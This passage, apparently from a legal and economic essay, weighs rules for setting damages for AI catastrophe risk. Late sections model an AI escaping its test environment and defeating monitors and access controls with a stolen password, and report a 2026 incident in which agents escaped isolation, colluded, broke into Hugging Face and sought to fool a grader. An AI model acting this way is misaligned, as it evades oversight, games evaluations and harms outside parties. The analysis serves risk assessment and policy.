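Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, for people with no probabilities to work with. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the person could have had if she had known the truth. A person following the rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A court that knew the true probability would set the award equal to the expected harm, so its regret is the difference between the award and that amount.

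Measured in dollars, an award of A could be too low by as much as $100 billion − A, or too high by as much as A − $1 million. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

A = ($100 billion + $1 million) / 2, or about $50 billion

Measured as a ratio, the award could be too low by a factor of $100 billion / A, or too high by a factor of A / $1 million. These are equal when

A = √($100 billion × $1 million), or about $316 million

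This award is at most 316 times too high or too low, whereas $50 billion could be 50,000 times too high. It equals the median award because both are at the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, although using minimax regret does not require assuming that the probability is spread evenly.

Dollars measure society's losses better than ratios do. Suppose a company expects to pay the award if it releases a system, so it releases the system only if doing so is worth more than the award. A $50 billion award could allow a release worth slightly more than that with $100 billion of expected harm, or stop a release worth slightly less with only $1 million of expected harm. Either mistake costs society about $50 billion. A $316 million award could allow a release worth $400 million with $100 billion of expected harm. By the ratio measure, that mistake is no worse than stopping a nearly harmless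 release worth $300 million.

Even when losses are measured in dollars, the award that minimax regret recommends depends on how valuable releases can be. If no release is worth more than $20 billion, stopping one costs at most $20 billion, while any award low enough to let one through risks a loss of at least $80 billion. Minimax regret then recommends any award above $20 billion, which in effect bans all releases.

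### Precautionary principles

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Under its weak form, scientific uncertainty about a danger does not justify failing to take worthwhile precautions. A court that followed this form could not refuse an award merely because the experts disagreed. But it does not set an amount, so awards of $1 million and $100 billion would both satisfy it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a stronger form for catastrophes. He argues that when regulators cannot assign probabilities, they should pay special attention to the worst outcomes and may sometimes choose the policy that eliminates the worst of them, while still considering the cost.

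The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maxmin only under three conditions taken from John Rawls. Reliable probabilities must be unavailable, the people deciding must care little about gains above the minimum that maxmin guarantees, and the other options must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

If a court thought an AI release met these conditions and treated underdeterrence as the error to avoid, it would award $100 billion. The condition about gains is hard to meet, because people may care a great deal about the medicines or scientific discoveries that a system could produce. An award also does not rule out catastrophe, since a company that valued a release at $150 billion could accept a $100 billion award and go ahead. Catastrophic precaution therefore supports a ban or a licence better than it supports a particular amount of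 damages.

### Who chooses the range

Under these rules, a court doesn't have to choose a single probability, but it must still choose the range. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if she applied maxmin to some set of probabilities. They derive that set from her preferences, so a court cannot use their theorem to decide which experts' estimates to include.

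The choice matters a great deal, as the table shows for two changes to the illustrative range.

| Rule | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 | Top lowered to 1 in 100 | Bottom lowered to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, fearing underdeterrence | $100 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Minimax regret in dollars | $50 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Alpha-maxmin, 1% weight on the top | $1 billion | $101 million | $1 billion |
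| Minimax regret as a ratio | $316 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Maxmin, fearing overdeterrence | $1 million | $1 million | $1,000 |

One extreme witness could therefore determine the award. Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI in general will cause a catastrophe at 99.99%. If a court accepted testimony that the defendant's system had the same chance, maxmin would raise the award to about $1 trillion, whatever the other witnesses said. The defendant could exploit the ratio version of minimax regret in the same way, by finding an expert who put the probability at one in a billion.

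To remove implausible estimates, a court would do better to exclude those that rest on unreliable methods, as Rule 702 already requires in federal courts, than to discard the least likely 5% of the range. That would require deciding how likely each part of the range is, and a court that could do that could have used the mean. A judge can reject a guess with no method behind it without assigning it a probability. Judges would still disagree about which estimates to exclude, and under most of these rules a tenfold change in the top of the range changes the award nearly tenfold.

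### Dangers on both sides

Sunstein argues that the strongest versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because stopping an activity can be dangerous too. Suppose the defendant's system would prevent a different $1 trillion catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and the probability of that catastrophe without the system also lies between one in a million and one in ten. Releasing the system and cancelling the release then have the same worst case, $100 billion in expected harm, so maxmin gives no reason to prefer either, and a court can arrive at the $100 billion figure only if it ignores the pandemic.

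The plaintiffs can reply that damages are supposed to charge a company for the harm it does to others, while customers already pay it for the benefits. This reply works for ordinary products but less well for a system that prevents a pandemic, because most of the people it saved would never have paid for it. Minimax regret at least counts the loss from stopping a good release, though the court would need a range for the benefits as well as the harms.

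There is also disagreement about whether courts should be averse to ambiguity at all. A person who declines a bet on an urn with unknown odds affects only herself, but a court's caution costs the company and its customers money. If aversion to ambiguity is a mistake, the court should use its best estimate and perhaps correct for companies that make the mistake. If it is a reasonable response to ignorance, living with an unknown risk burdens the public in a way that an award equal to the expected harm does not cover. Economists who study accident law have built models on both assumptions.

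### Models of accident law under ambiguity

Joshua Teitelbaum published the first of these models in 2007. In it, the injurer does not know the odds of an accident and may be optimistic or pessimistic about them. Ambiguity does not affect the victim or the court, and the victim can do nothing to prevent the accident. *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity* (Franzoni 2015) summarises the result as follows. The injurer's choice of care tends to be biased, and negligence tends to outperform strict liability because the injurer only has to decide whether to meet the court's standard, rather than choose exactly how much care to take.

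Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extend the model to accidents that the victim can also help prevent. Both parties distrust their own probabilities to the same degree, δ, and share the same level of pessimism, α. They value a choice at

δ(1 − α) × best outcome + δα × worst outcome + (1 − δ) × expected outcome

An accident with probability π then gets a weight of δα + (1 − δ)π in the injurer's decision. For rare accidents, a little pessimism distorts this weight far more than a little optimism does. Suppose a company puts the chance of an accident at 0.2%, distrusts that figure by 10% (δ = 0.1), and splits its distrust evenly between the best and worst outcomes (α = 0.5). The weight is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.002, or about 5.2%, so the company acts as if the accident were 26 times as likely as it thinks. If the company were wholly optimistic (α = 0), the weight would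 be 0.18%.

Under strict liability, a pessimistic company takes too much care and may abandon projects worth pursuing. Under negligence, it takes exactly the care the court requires, because that removes its liability. An optimistic company also usually meets the standard. In one of Chakravarty and Kelsey's examples, where the chance of an accident is 25%, even a wholly optimistic injurer meets it unless its distrust exceeds about 94%.

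Chakravarty and Kelsey also propose a scheme that uses punitive damages. Victims bear their own losses if the injurer took the required care and the damage stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, the injurer pays for the damage plus a fine, even if it took the required care. The threshold is so high that damage exceeds it only if both sides have been careless in ways the court cannot observe. The injurer takes more care because it gives too much weight to the threat of the fine, and the victims take care because they expect no compensation. If the parties are averse to ambiguity, the threat can produce the right behaviour without anyone paying the fine.

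This would strengthen the case for catastrophe-scaled awards if developers were reliably pessimistic. But Chakravarty and Kelsey note that people most often like ambiguity when they face losses and very unlikely events, and an AI catastrophe is both. They also warn that a large fine may make a firm close, and that the right fine depends on how averse to ambiguity the firm is. Their fine is due after a very large harm, when an AI developer may be unable to pay, whereas Weil's award follows a near-miss. Their scheme also depends on their model of ambiguity, and they acknowledge that the scheme fails under a leading alternative model.

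Both models also assume that the court, unlike the parties, knows the probability of an accident. Chakravarty and Kelsey suggest that the court could estimate it from similar past accidents. No court could do this for an AI catastrophe. Applied to one, their argument for negligence therefore assumes that the court can set the right standard of care without the information whose absence makes the award hard to set.

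### When ignorance is a real cost

Franzoni's 2015 model treats aversion to ambiguity as reasonable. Both sides are averse to it, and both have the same average estimate of the probability. The cost of ambiguity to whoever bears a loss L is roughly

½ × θ × (variance of beliefs about the probability) × L²

where θ measures aversion to ambiguity. If a person thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the variance is four times as high as if she thinks it is 0.5% or 1.5%, and so is this cost, although the average is 1% in both cases.

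Liability rules cannot remove the cost of uncertainty, but they can determine who bears it. Strict liability is better when the company tolerates uncertainty at least as well as the victims, perhaps because it has more precise estimates. Negligence is better when there are enough victims, because each person's cost rises with the square of their loss, so spreading the loss reduces the total cost. In a related paper, Franzoni finds that negligence suits correlated harms that fall on many people, as those from an AI catastrophe would.

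Neither finding supports larger awards. Franzoni concludes that damages under strict liability should usually be less than the harm, so that the two sides share the uncertainty. But the model assumes that the injurer cannot escape responsibility, which removes the usual reason for punitive damages, and its approximation works best for small losses. *The Negligence Rule Specificity under Radical Uncertainty* comes closer to Weil's concern, finding that strict liability produces the best level of care if the injurer can pay for the damage, but not if the injurer has too little wealth.

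Franzoni's model also shows that ambiguity does not always justify more precaution. Suppose one safeguard leaves a 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A newer one is equally likely to leave no chance or a 0.8% chance, so it lowers the expected harm from $5 billion to $4 billion. A court using maxmin to prevent underdeterrence would charge a company $8 billion for using the newer safeguard but $5 billion for using the older one, so the company would keep the older, worse safeguard.

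Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, drops the assumption of a shared average. The parties are neutral towards both risk and ambiguity, but they disagree in ways that the evidence cannot settle. If injurers think harm is less likely than victims do, the best rule is strict liability with damages above the harm. Suppose a developer puts the probability at 0.1% and the public puts it at 1%. Each extra dollar of damages costs the developer a tenth of a cent in expectation, while the public values it at one cent.

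This comes closest to describing the dispute over AI, and it favours punitive damages. But the benefit depends on victims expecting to collect the money if the harm occurs, and they could not collect it after an uninsurable catastrophe. Franzoni also warns that damages far above the harm may lead companies to spend more on precautions than is justified by even the most optimistic beliefs about how well those precautions work.

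### How companies would respond

Under maxmin aimed at underdeterrence, a company that can pay only $20 billion would save money only after lowering the highest credible probability from 10% to below 2%. Under minimax regret in dollars, the threshold would be 4%. If the highest credible probability gets a 1% weight, the award starts at $1 billion, which the company can pay, so every reduction in that probability saves it money.

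But the smaller award gives the company a reason to avoid testing, just as awarding only what is firmly proved does. The award is $1 billion for an untested system, but would average $8.7 billion if a test revealed the true probability. Applying maxmin to underdeterrence has the opposite effect, because the award for an untested system is $100 billion and a test can only lower it.

A statute could make the awards very predictable by fixing the range, the rule and any weight in advance. If it set the range at one in a million to one in ten and the weight at 1%, the jury would not have to estimate a probability. But every company would owe about $1 billion per $1 trillion of potential harm, however safe its system was. To reward safer systems, the statute would have to set different ranges for different test results or safeguards, and lawyers would then argue about which range applied.

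## The view that courts should not put a number on the risk

Every rule discussed so far requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe was, even if only as one end of a range. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such estimates. They think the figures are guesses, and that people trust them too much because they look like measurements. Their argument is about policy, but it could apply to damages, because a court that orders a company to pay $2 billion is also using the power of the state.

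### The case against the forecasts

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

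A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on technology and government, and nobody has a tested model of either.

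That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which she might defend by her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show that such a record is almost no evidence of her skill with rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the squared-error score. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions. If a $1 trillion catastrophe had a one in a million chance, the second forecaster would put it at 1%, and her testimony would support an award of $10 billion instead of $1 million. No court could detect this error from her record.

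Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about it may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules also push estimates up, because a forecaster who is unsure of the probability scores best by reporting the mean of her range, even if the median is closer to what she believes. But the effect of scoring rules is not an objection to Weil's formula, because an award equal to the expected harm requires the mean.

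Their deeper concern is that a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability must therefore be able to justify it. They don't object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions, so an insurer may price a policy on a hunch, because the customer can go elsewhere. A court needs a stronger basis for its estimate because a defendant cannot refuse the verdict.

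The argument applies less to a single AI system than to AI in general. Repeated tests of one system give a reasonable reference class for what it can do, though not for whether it would cause a catastrophe.

### Two replies

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" is a prediction, and listeners will disagree about what the word means. Numbers also show how opinion shifts as evidence arrives. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24.

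This is good evidence that forecasts of wars can be useful, but it does not show that anyone can tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a one in a million risk. Hickman puts less weight on the exact figures than on identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe and deciding how much risk is too much. A policymaker can use forecasts this way, but a jury applying Weil's formula has to multiply a specific probability by $1 trillion.

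The other reply is that an uncertain risk may be high as well as low. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* mocks the inference that because nobody knows what AI will do, it will be fine. Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far, but they conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. A court that awards only what is firmly proved puts a similar burden on the plaintiff, and companies then pay very little for risks that nobody can measure.

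### What a refusal implies

A court that declines to estimate the probability still has to set an award. If it has no figure for N, the expected uninsurable harm in Weil's formula, the catastrophe part of the award is zero, as if the jury had found that a catastrophe was impossible. The company would pay only the $10 million in compensation to the patients in the clinical trial, whether the risk was one in a billion or one in ten.

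Regulators have argued about this problem for decades, because American agencies must compare the costs and benefits of major rules but often cannot measure the benefits. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, examined all 106 major rules that agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. Agencies fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. For 56, they gave no figure at all for the costs, the benefits or both. The economist Robert Hahn had counted missing benefits as zero, arguing that this gives agencies a reason to collect data and that any other number would be arbitrary.

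Masur and Posner answer that zero is "even more arbitrary" than an expert's guess. They imagine a factory that exposes 100 workers to a chemical. The chemical causes cancer in rats at huge doses, but nobody has studied its effects on people. An experienced official guesses that each worker has a 1% chance of dying of cancer, and that half of them will have ten headaches a year. At $6 million per life and $20 per headache, masks would be worth $6,010,000 and cost $1 million. An economist who insists on proof would value the masks at nothing and reject them.

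By the same reasoning, an award can imply a probability even if the court never states one. Suppose a court refuses to consider catastrophe but orders the clinical trial company to pay punitive damages of seven times the patients' compensation, the multiple that the Massachusetts court upheld in *Fontaine*. The $70 million award equals the expected harm of a $1 trillion catastrophe with a probability of about 1 in 14,000. The court has set damages as if that were the risk, without giving anyone a chance to dispute it.

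But guesses are easier to defend in regulation than in court. The official's figure could be six times too high and the masks would still be worth buying, whereas an award scaled to the risk would be off by the same factor as the guess. Masur and Posner would also make agencies publish their guesses and review them after one or five years. Such a review can use experience to correct a guess about headaches, but can hardly do so for a guess about extinction.

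In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). Newsday reported that the agency said its earlier figures led the public to think these effects were better understood than they were, an argument similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* says that without estimates nobody can compare the benefits with the costs. The agency's head told Congress in May that it was working on a more precise method, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). Refusing to give a number is harder to justify for air pollution than for AI, because the agency had enough data to estimate that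 an earlier rule would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths.

Courts can answer some questions about liability without putting a number on the risk. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a study of lawsuits over wildfires and rising seas, suggests asking whether regulation already covers the risk, whether the defendant creates the risk or reduces it, and whether the suit addresses the underlying cause. Suing the US Forest Service over small preventive burns, for example, may lead to larger fires. These questions could help a court decide whether an AI developer should pay anything extra, but a legislature would have to supply a rule for setting the amount.

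### Hanson's schedule of warning signs

Robin Hanson's checklist formula, which Weil found arbitrary, is such a rule. Hanson set it out in *Foom Liability*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself very rapidly and escapes control.) Hanson dislikes policies that depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, and wants one that helps a great deal if the risk is high and costs little if it is low. Developers would be strictly liable, would have to carry insurance, and would owe total damages of

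D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a fixed factor above 1. The exponent *k* (Hanson writes N, which Weil uses for expected harm) counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
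- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property.

In the clinical trial, H is $10 million. The system deceived people and acted as an agent, so *k* is at least 2. The patients could argue that the company also monitored it negligently and that it could do a wide range of tasks, which would make *k* 4. If M is also $10 million, the company owes:

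| Conditions present | F = 2 | F = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $80 million | $2 billion |
| 3 | $160 million | $20 billion |
| 4 | $320 million | $200 billion |
| 8 | $5.1 billion | $2 quadrillion |

When F is 10, each disputed condition matters as much as a tenfold disagreement about the probability. This strengthens Weil's objection that many of the conditions are matters of degree. Weil also told Filan that the case for weighting the conditions equally was weak, and that the formula was only loosely related to the risk that courts should care about. Legislators could weight the conditions differently and define them more precisely, but they would then have to decide how much more deception adds to a system's danger than theft does.

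The schedule does avoid one estimate, as Hanson wanted, because nobody has to know the probability of catastrophe in advance. Suppose there is one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 500 near-misses like the clinical trial. An award of $2 billion per near-miss then makes companies expect to pay for the whole risk, however often near-misses happen. If AI turns out to be fairly safe and near-misses are rare, companies will seldom pay.

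But setting M and F still requires knowing the ratio of near-misses to catastrophes. Two conditions imply a ratio of about 1 in 500 if F is 10, and about 1 in 14,000 if F is 2. Hanson suggests that people who accept the general approach could then argue about the values of M and F. That argument would largely repeat the one about how dangerous AI is. A response also titled *Foom Liability* recalls a first impression that the scheme amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI. It might if F is 10, but if F is 2, a company could treat the awards as a cost of doing business.

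### A threshold of harm

A legislature could instead make it easier to win compensation for disasters that do happen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any American state could adopt. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. For most of these thresholds, harm can be added up over twelve months. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or shift the cost to a customer by contract.

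Under the bill, courts would not need to know the probability of a catastrophe, because the developer would pay only for harm that had occurred. The bill does not cover near-misses or provide for punitive damages. The clinical trial would not qualify because it injured only 100 people and killed none, so the patients would have to sue under existing law.

The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), predicts a "powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. That is plausible for a $2 billion disaster. For a $1 trillion disaster, a developer that could pay $20 billion would expect to pay two cents for each dollar of expected harm, and nothing if no court survived. Requiring insurance would raise that amount, but the bill does not require it. For uninsurable harm, the bill therefore has nearly the same effect as simply refusing to put a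 number on the risk.

The thresholds are not estimates of risk. An Illinois bill uses a similar definition, 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, for the opposite purpose. It would protect developers from liability for such disasters if they did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

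### A fee before training

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes charging developers before any harm occurs. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would act as the insurer of last resort. An agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probabilities in a regular survey, perhaps once a year.

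Developers have a reason to understate the risk. To counter this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers and also predicts how the others will answer. The agency pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. An expert who believes that most of the others are honest will then earn the most on average by being honest too. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee.

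This scheme makes the probability explicit. If the experts settled on 0.2% for a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $2 billion, the same as Weil's award. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the experts' answers are still guesses, even though the survey rewards honesty. If the answers were spread over the illustrative range, the agency would also have to choose between a fee of $8.7 billion, based on the mean, and one of $316 million, based on the median.

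A fee still has some advantages over an award. It does not require a near-miss, and the company knows the amount before it commits to training. Competing developers face the same risk estimate instead of separate estimates from different juries. Trout would spend the revenue on AI safety research, adding public money to the projects that developers chose to support.

The proposal is weakest in how it sets the fee. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If nothing else counted, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for training runs of the same size. Weil told Filan that a carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A developer could reduce its fee by adopting particular safeguards only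 if the survey asked about them.

### A cap on liability

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, nobody else is liable, and the operator must carry insurance. In return, the law limits what the industry can owe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes this regime and recommends the same structure for AI disasters that are catastrophic but still insurable.

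Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap on liability need not make it less careful. A cap well above the company's own assets, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, would make it pay for more of the harm. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less.

With a $200 billion cap, a developer would pay for at most a fifth of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would owe nothing for the remaining $800 billion, however likely the catastrophe was. Insurers would still need a probability for the part below the cap. At one in a million, the expected payout is $200,000, and at one in ten it is $20 billion. The cap reduces the sums in dispute but does not narrow the disagreement among experts. If insurance policies are limited to around $10 billion, as Weil told Filan, the government would have to back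 nearly all of the cover.

The nuclear regime shows how easily a risk-based fee can become crude. The government charged plants for the share of the cover it provided at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout observes that this could not have encouraged operators to take more care, except in choosing a plant's size. The rate also implied a level of risk per unit of power, which no plant had to prove or dispute.

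Trout's plan for AI would also cover harm from incidents that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. To apply that test, a court would have to decide whether the probability of catastrophe was high enough, which is easier than finding the exact figure. The company would then owe compensation only for the harm it had done.

### What companies would face

In the clinical trial, only Hanson's schedule and Trout's fee would make the company pay for the risk of catastrophe.

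| Approach | Where the probability goes | Payment for catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | The court treats it as zero | None |
| Hanson's schedule, F = 10 | M and F | About $2 billion to $200 billion |
| Model bill | Nobody estimates it, and harm beyond the firm's means counts as zero | None |
| Trout's fee | The expert survey | $2 billion if the experts say 0.2% |
| Nuclear-style cap | The insurance premium, and zero above the cap | Only the premium |

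Simply refusing to put a number on the risk is the most predictable approach and deters the least. The model bill is also fairly predictable, because the amount depends on actual losses, but a developer just below a threshold may escape strict liability. The fee is the easiest to plan for, though it may change after the next survey.

Companies can predict damages under Hanson's schedule only to the extent that its conditions are clear, but they can use it to find specific ways to reduce those damages. With F at 10, a developer that prevents its system from deceiving people cuts its potential damages by nine-tenths and doesn't have to persuade a jury that the risk has fallen. It gains nothing from a safeguard that affects none of the eight conditions, however effective the safeguard is. It could also save money by building systems that do fewer kinds of task, which may make them less useful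 without making them much safer.

Juries that disagree will overcharge some developers and undercharge others, whereas an error in a number fixed by statute affects every developer. If a legislature sets a factor or fee ten times too high, all developers overpay and useful systems may never reach the market; if the number is ten times too low, they all take too much risk. A legislature can at least amend the number as near-misses accumulate, as Masur and Posner would have regulators do with their guesses, and the new number would apply to every company at once.

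## Whether a near-miss can show how likely catastrophe was

Weil expects a jury to learn something from a near-miss about how dangerous the system was. Nuclear engineers have been estimating probabilities from near-misses since 1979, using a method called accident precursor analysis. Their experience gives some idea of how much a jury could learn.

### How nuclear regulators analyse a near-miss

In 1978 a committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to use past problems at power plants to learn more about the risk of accidents. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island the next year, the NRC started a programme to do this. Its analysts look for precursors, which are events that did not damage a reactor's core but made damage more likely.

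The analysts' model of each plant consists of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. Each path ends either safely or in core damage. A fault tree lists the ways a single safety system can fail, such as a pump not starting or an operator making a mistake. It supplies the probability for that system's branch.

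When a plant reports an incident, the analysts change the model to match it. Anything that failed gets a failure probability of 1. Everything else keeps its usual failure probability, even if it worked during the incident. The analysts then use the model to calculate the probability that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. If equipment was broken but no accident began, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

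According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event normally counts as a precursor if its result is at least one in a million. If the result is at least one in 1,000, the event is a significant precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress. A first screening removes about 85% of incident reports. A second analyst checks every event that passes, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

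Some results are far above these thresholds. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of its safety equipment, and workers kept the core cool with improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC later estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

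In February 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio inspected the nozzles on top of its reactor vessel and found that three were leaking. Around one nozzle, corrosion had eaten through the vessel's steel head, leaving only a stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

Later that year the operator found two more problems. After a large leak, the emergency pumps draw water from a sump. Debris could have blocked the sump, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. But the lining had held, and no accident had begun.

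In the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the analysts estimated that the three problems together had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the previous year. Most of this came from one path. There was about a 3% chance that the vessel head would fail and cause a large leak, a 20% chance that debris would then block the sump, and an 80% chance that the operators could not recover from the blockage:

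0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

All three numbers depend on more than a count of past accidents. The 3% combines a model of the metal with experts' judgement about the state of the vessel head. The 20% is the geometric mean of estimates from 10% to 40%. Older models had put the chance of a blocked sump at 1 in 20,000, and a 1975 study had put it at one in a million "with no significant explanation provided". When engineers examined this barrier closely, at a plant with a debris problem, they raised its failure probability 4,000-fold. Using the old figure would have lowered the total only from 6 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, because there were other paths to core damage.

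The analysts could not calculate a margin of error for the total, so they reran the model with different assumptions. The results ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000, but the analysts considered the assumption behind the highest figure unrealistic. The next highest, 30 in 1,000, was still 15 times the lowest, even though engineers had been modelling this type of machine for decades.

### Known biases

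The method can produce estimates that are too high or too low. The NRC acknowledged in *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event* that its basic models left out some newer safety equipment and recovery procedures, which would tend to make the estimates too high. Most of the current models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which makes the estimates too low. Plants also don't usually have to report the failure of one of several duplicate systems, so analysts can miss two faults that overlapped.

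These errors matter less when the NRC uses the results as it originally intended. The programme's main aim was to measure the combined risk from all American plants, according to a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), edited by James Phimister, Vicki Bier and Howard Kunreuther. Over many incidents, some overestimates and underestimates cancel out. But a court has to put a figure on a single incident, so any error in that figure affects what the defendant pays.

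### A tree for an AI system

Suppose an AI system escapes from its test environment, and only two remaining barriers can prevent it from causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. An automatic monitor fails to stop a dangerous action 1 time in 10, and access controls fail to keep the system away from critical equipment 1 time in 100. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying that probability by the $1 trillion harm gives an award of $1 billion.

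Now suppose the system can steal an administrator's password and use it to switch off both. If the evaluators tested the access controls only while the monitor was working, their figure of 1 in 100 does not cover this case. If whatever defeats the monitor always defeats the access controls too, both fail 1 time in 10, and the award is $100 billion. Even if stolen passwords cause only a tenth of the monitor's failures, the probability that both fail is 1.09%, and the award is $10.9 billion. (If 1 in 100 were the access controls' failure rate under all conditions, the two could not fail together more often than that.)

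Nuclear engineers face the same problem when one flood can disable two pumps. The problem is worse for AI, because a system that has found a way past one barrier may then look for a way past the next.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Later that year the French non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. These models divide an attack into steps, and experts use AI systems' scores on standard tests to estimate how much AI helps attackers. There have been many cyberattacks, so at least the starting figures are based on some data. A model of how an AI system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe would have no past cases to draw on.

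### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 shows how much of a tree investigators can fill in. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped that environment, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

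OpenAI let researchers from Redwood Research and the independent evaluator METR examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, each working on its own test, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly sought information about how an automatic grader would mark their work, so that they could fool it.

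A court that wanted to know how close this came to a catastrophe could start with the following tree:

| Branch | What the investigations found |
|---|---|
| Agents escape and communicate | This happened, so the probability is 1 |
| Agents join an attack on outsiders | More than 90% of 533 agents already on the message board did |
| Monitoring fails to raise the alarm | The relevant monitors were not running, so the probability is 1 |
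| Staff fail to act on warnings in time | They missed several, but nobody has measured a rate |
| Agents try to do catastrophic harm | Outside the scope of METR's investigation |
| Outside defences fail to stop them | No estimate |

Even the measured branches may be inaccurate. The 533 agents read the same messages and often took assignments from the same few coordinators, so they are closer to one independent observation than to 533. The rate also depends on the setting. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If the plaintiffs were suing over a public release, the test figure could be far too high.

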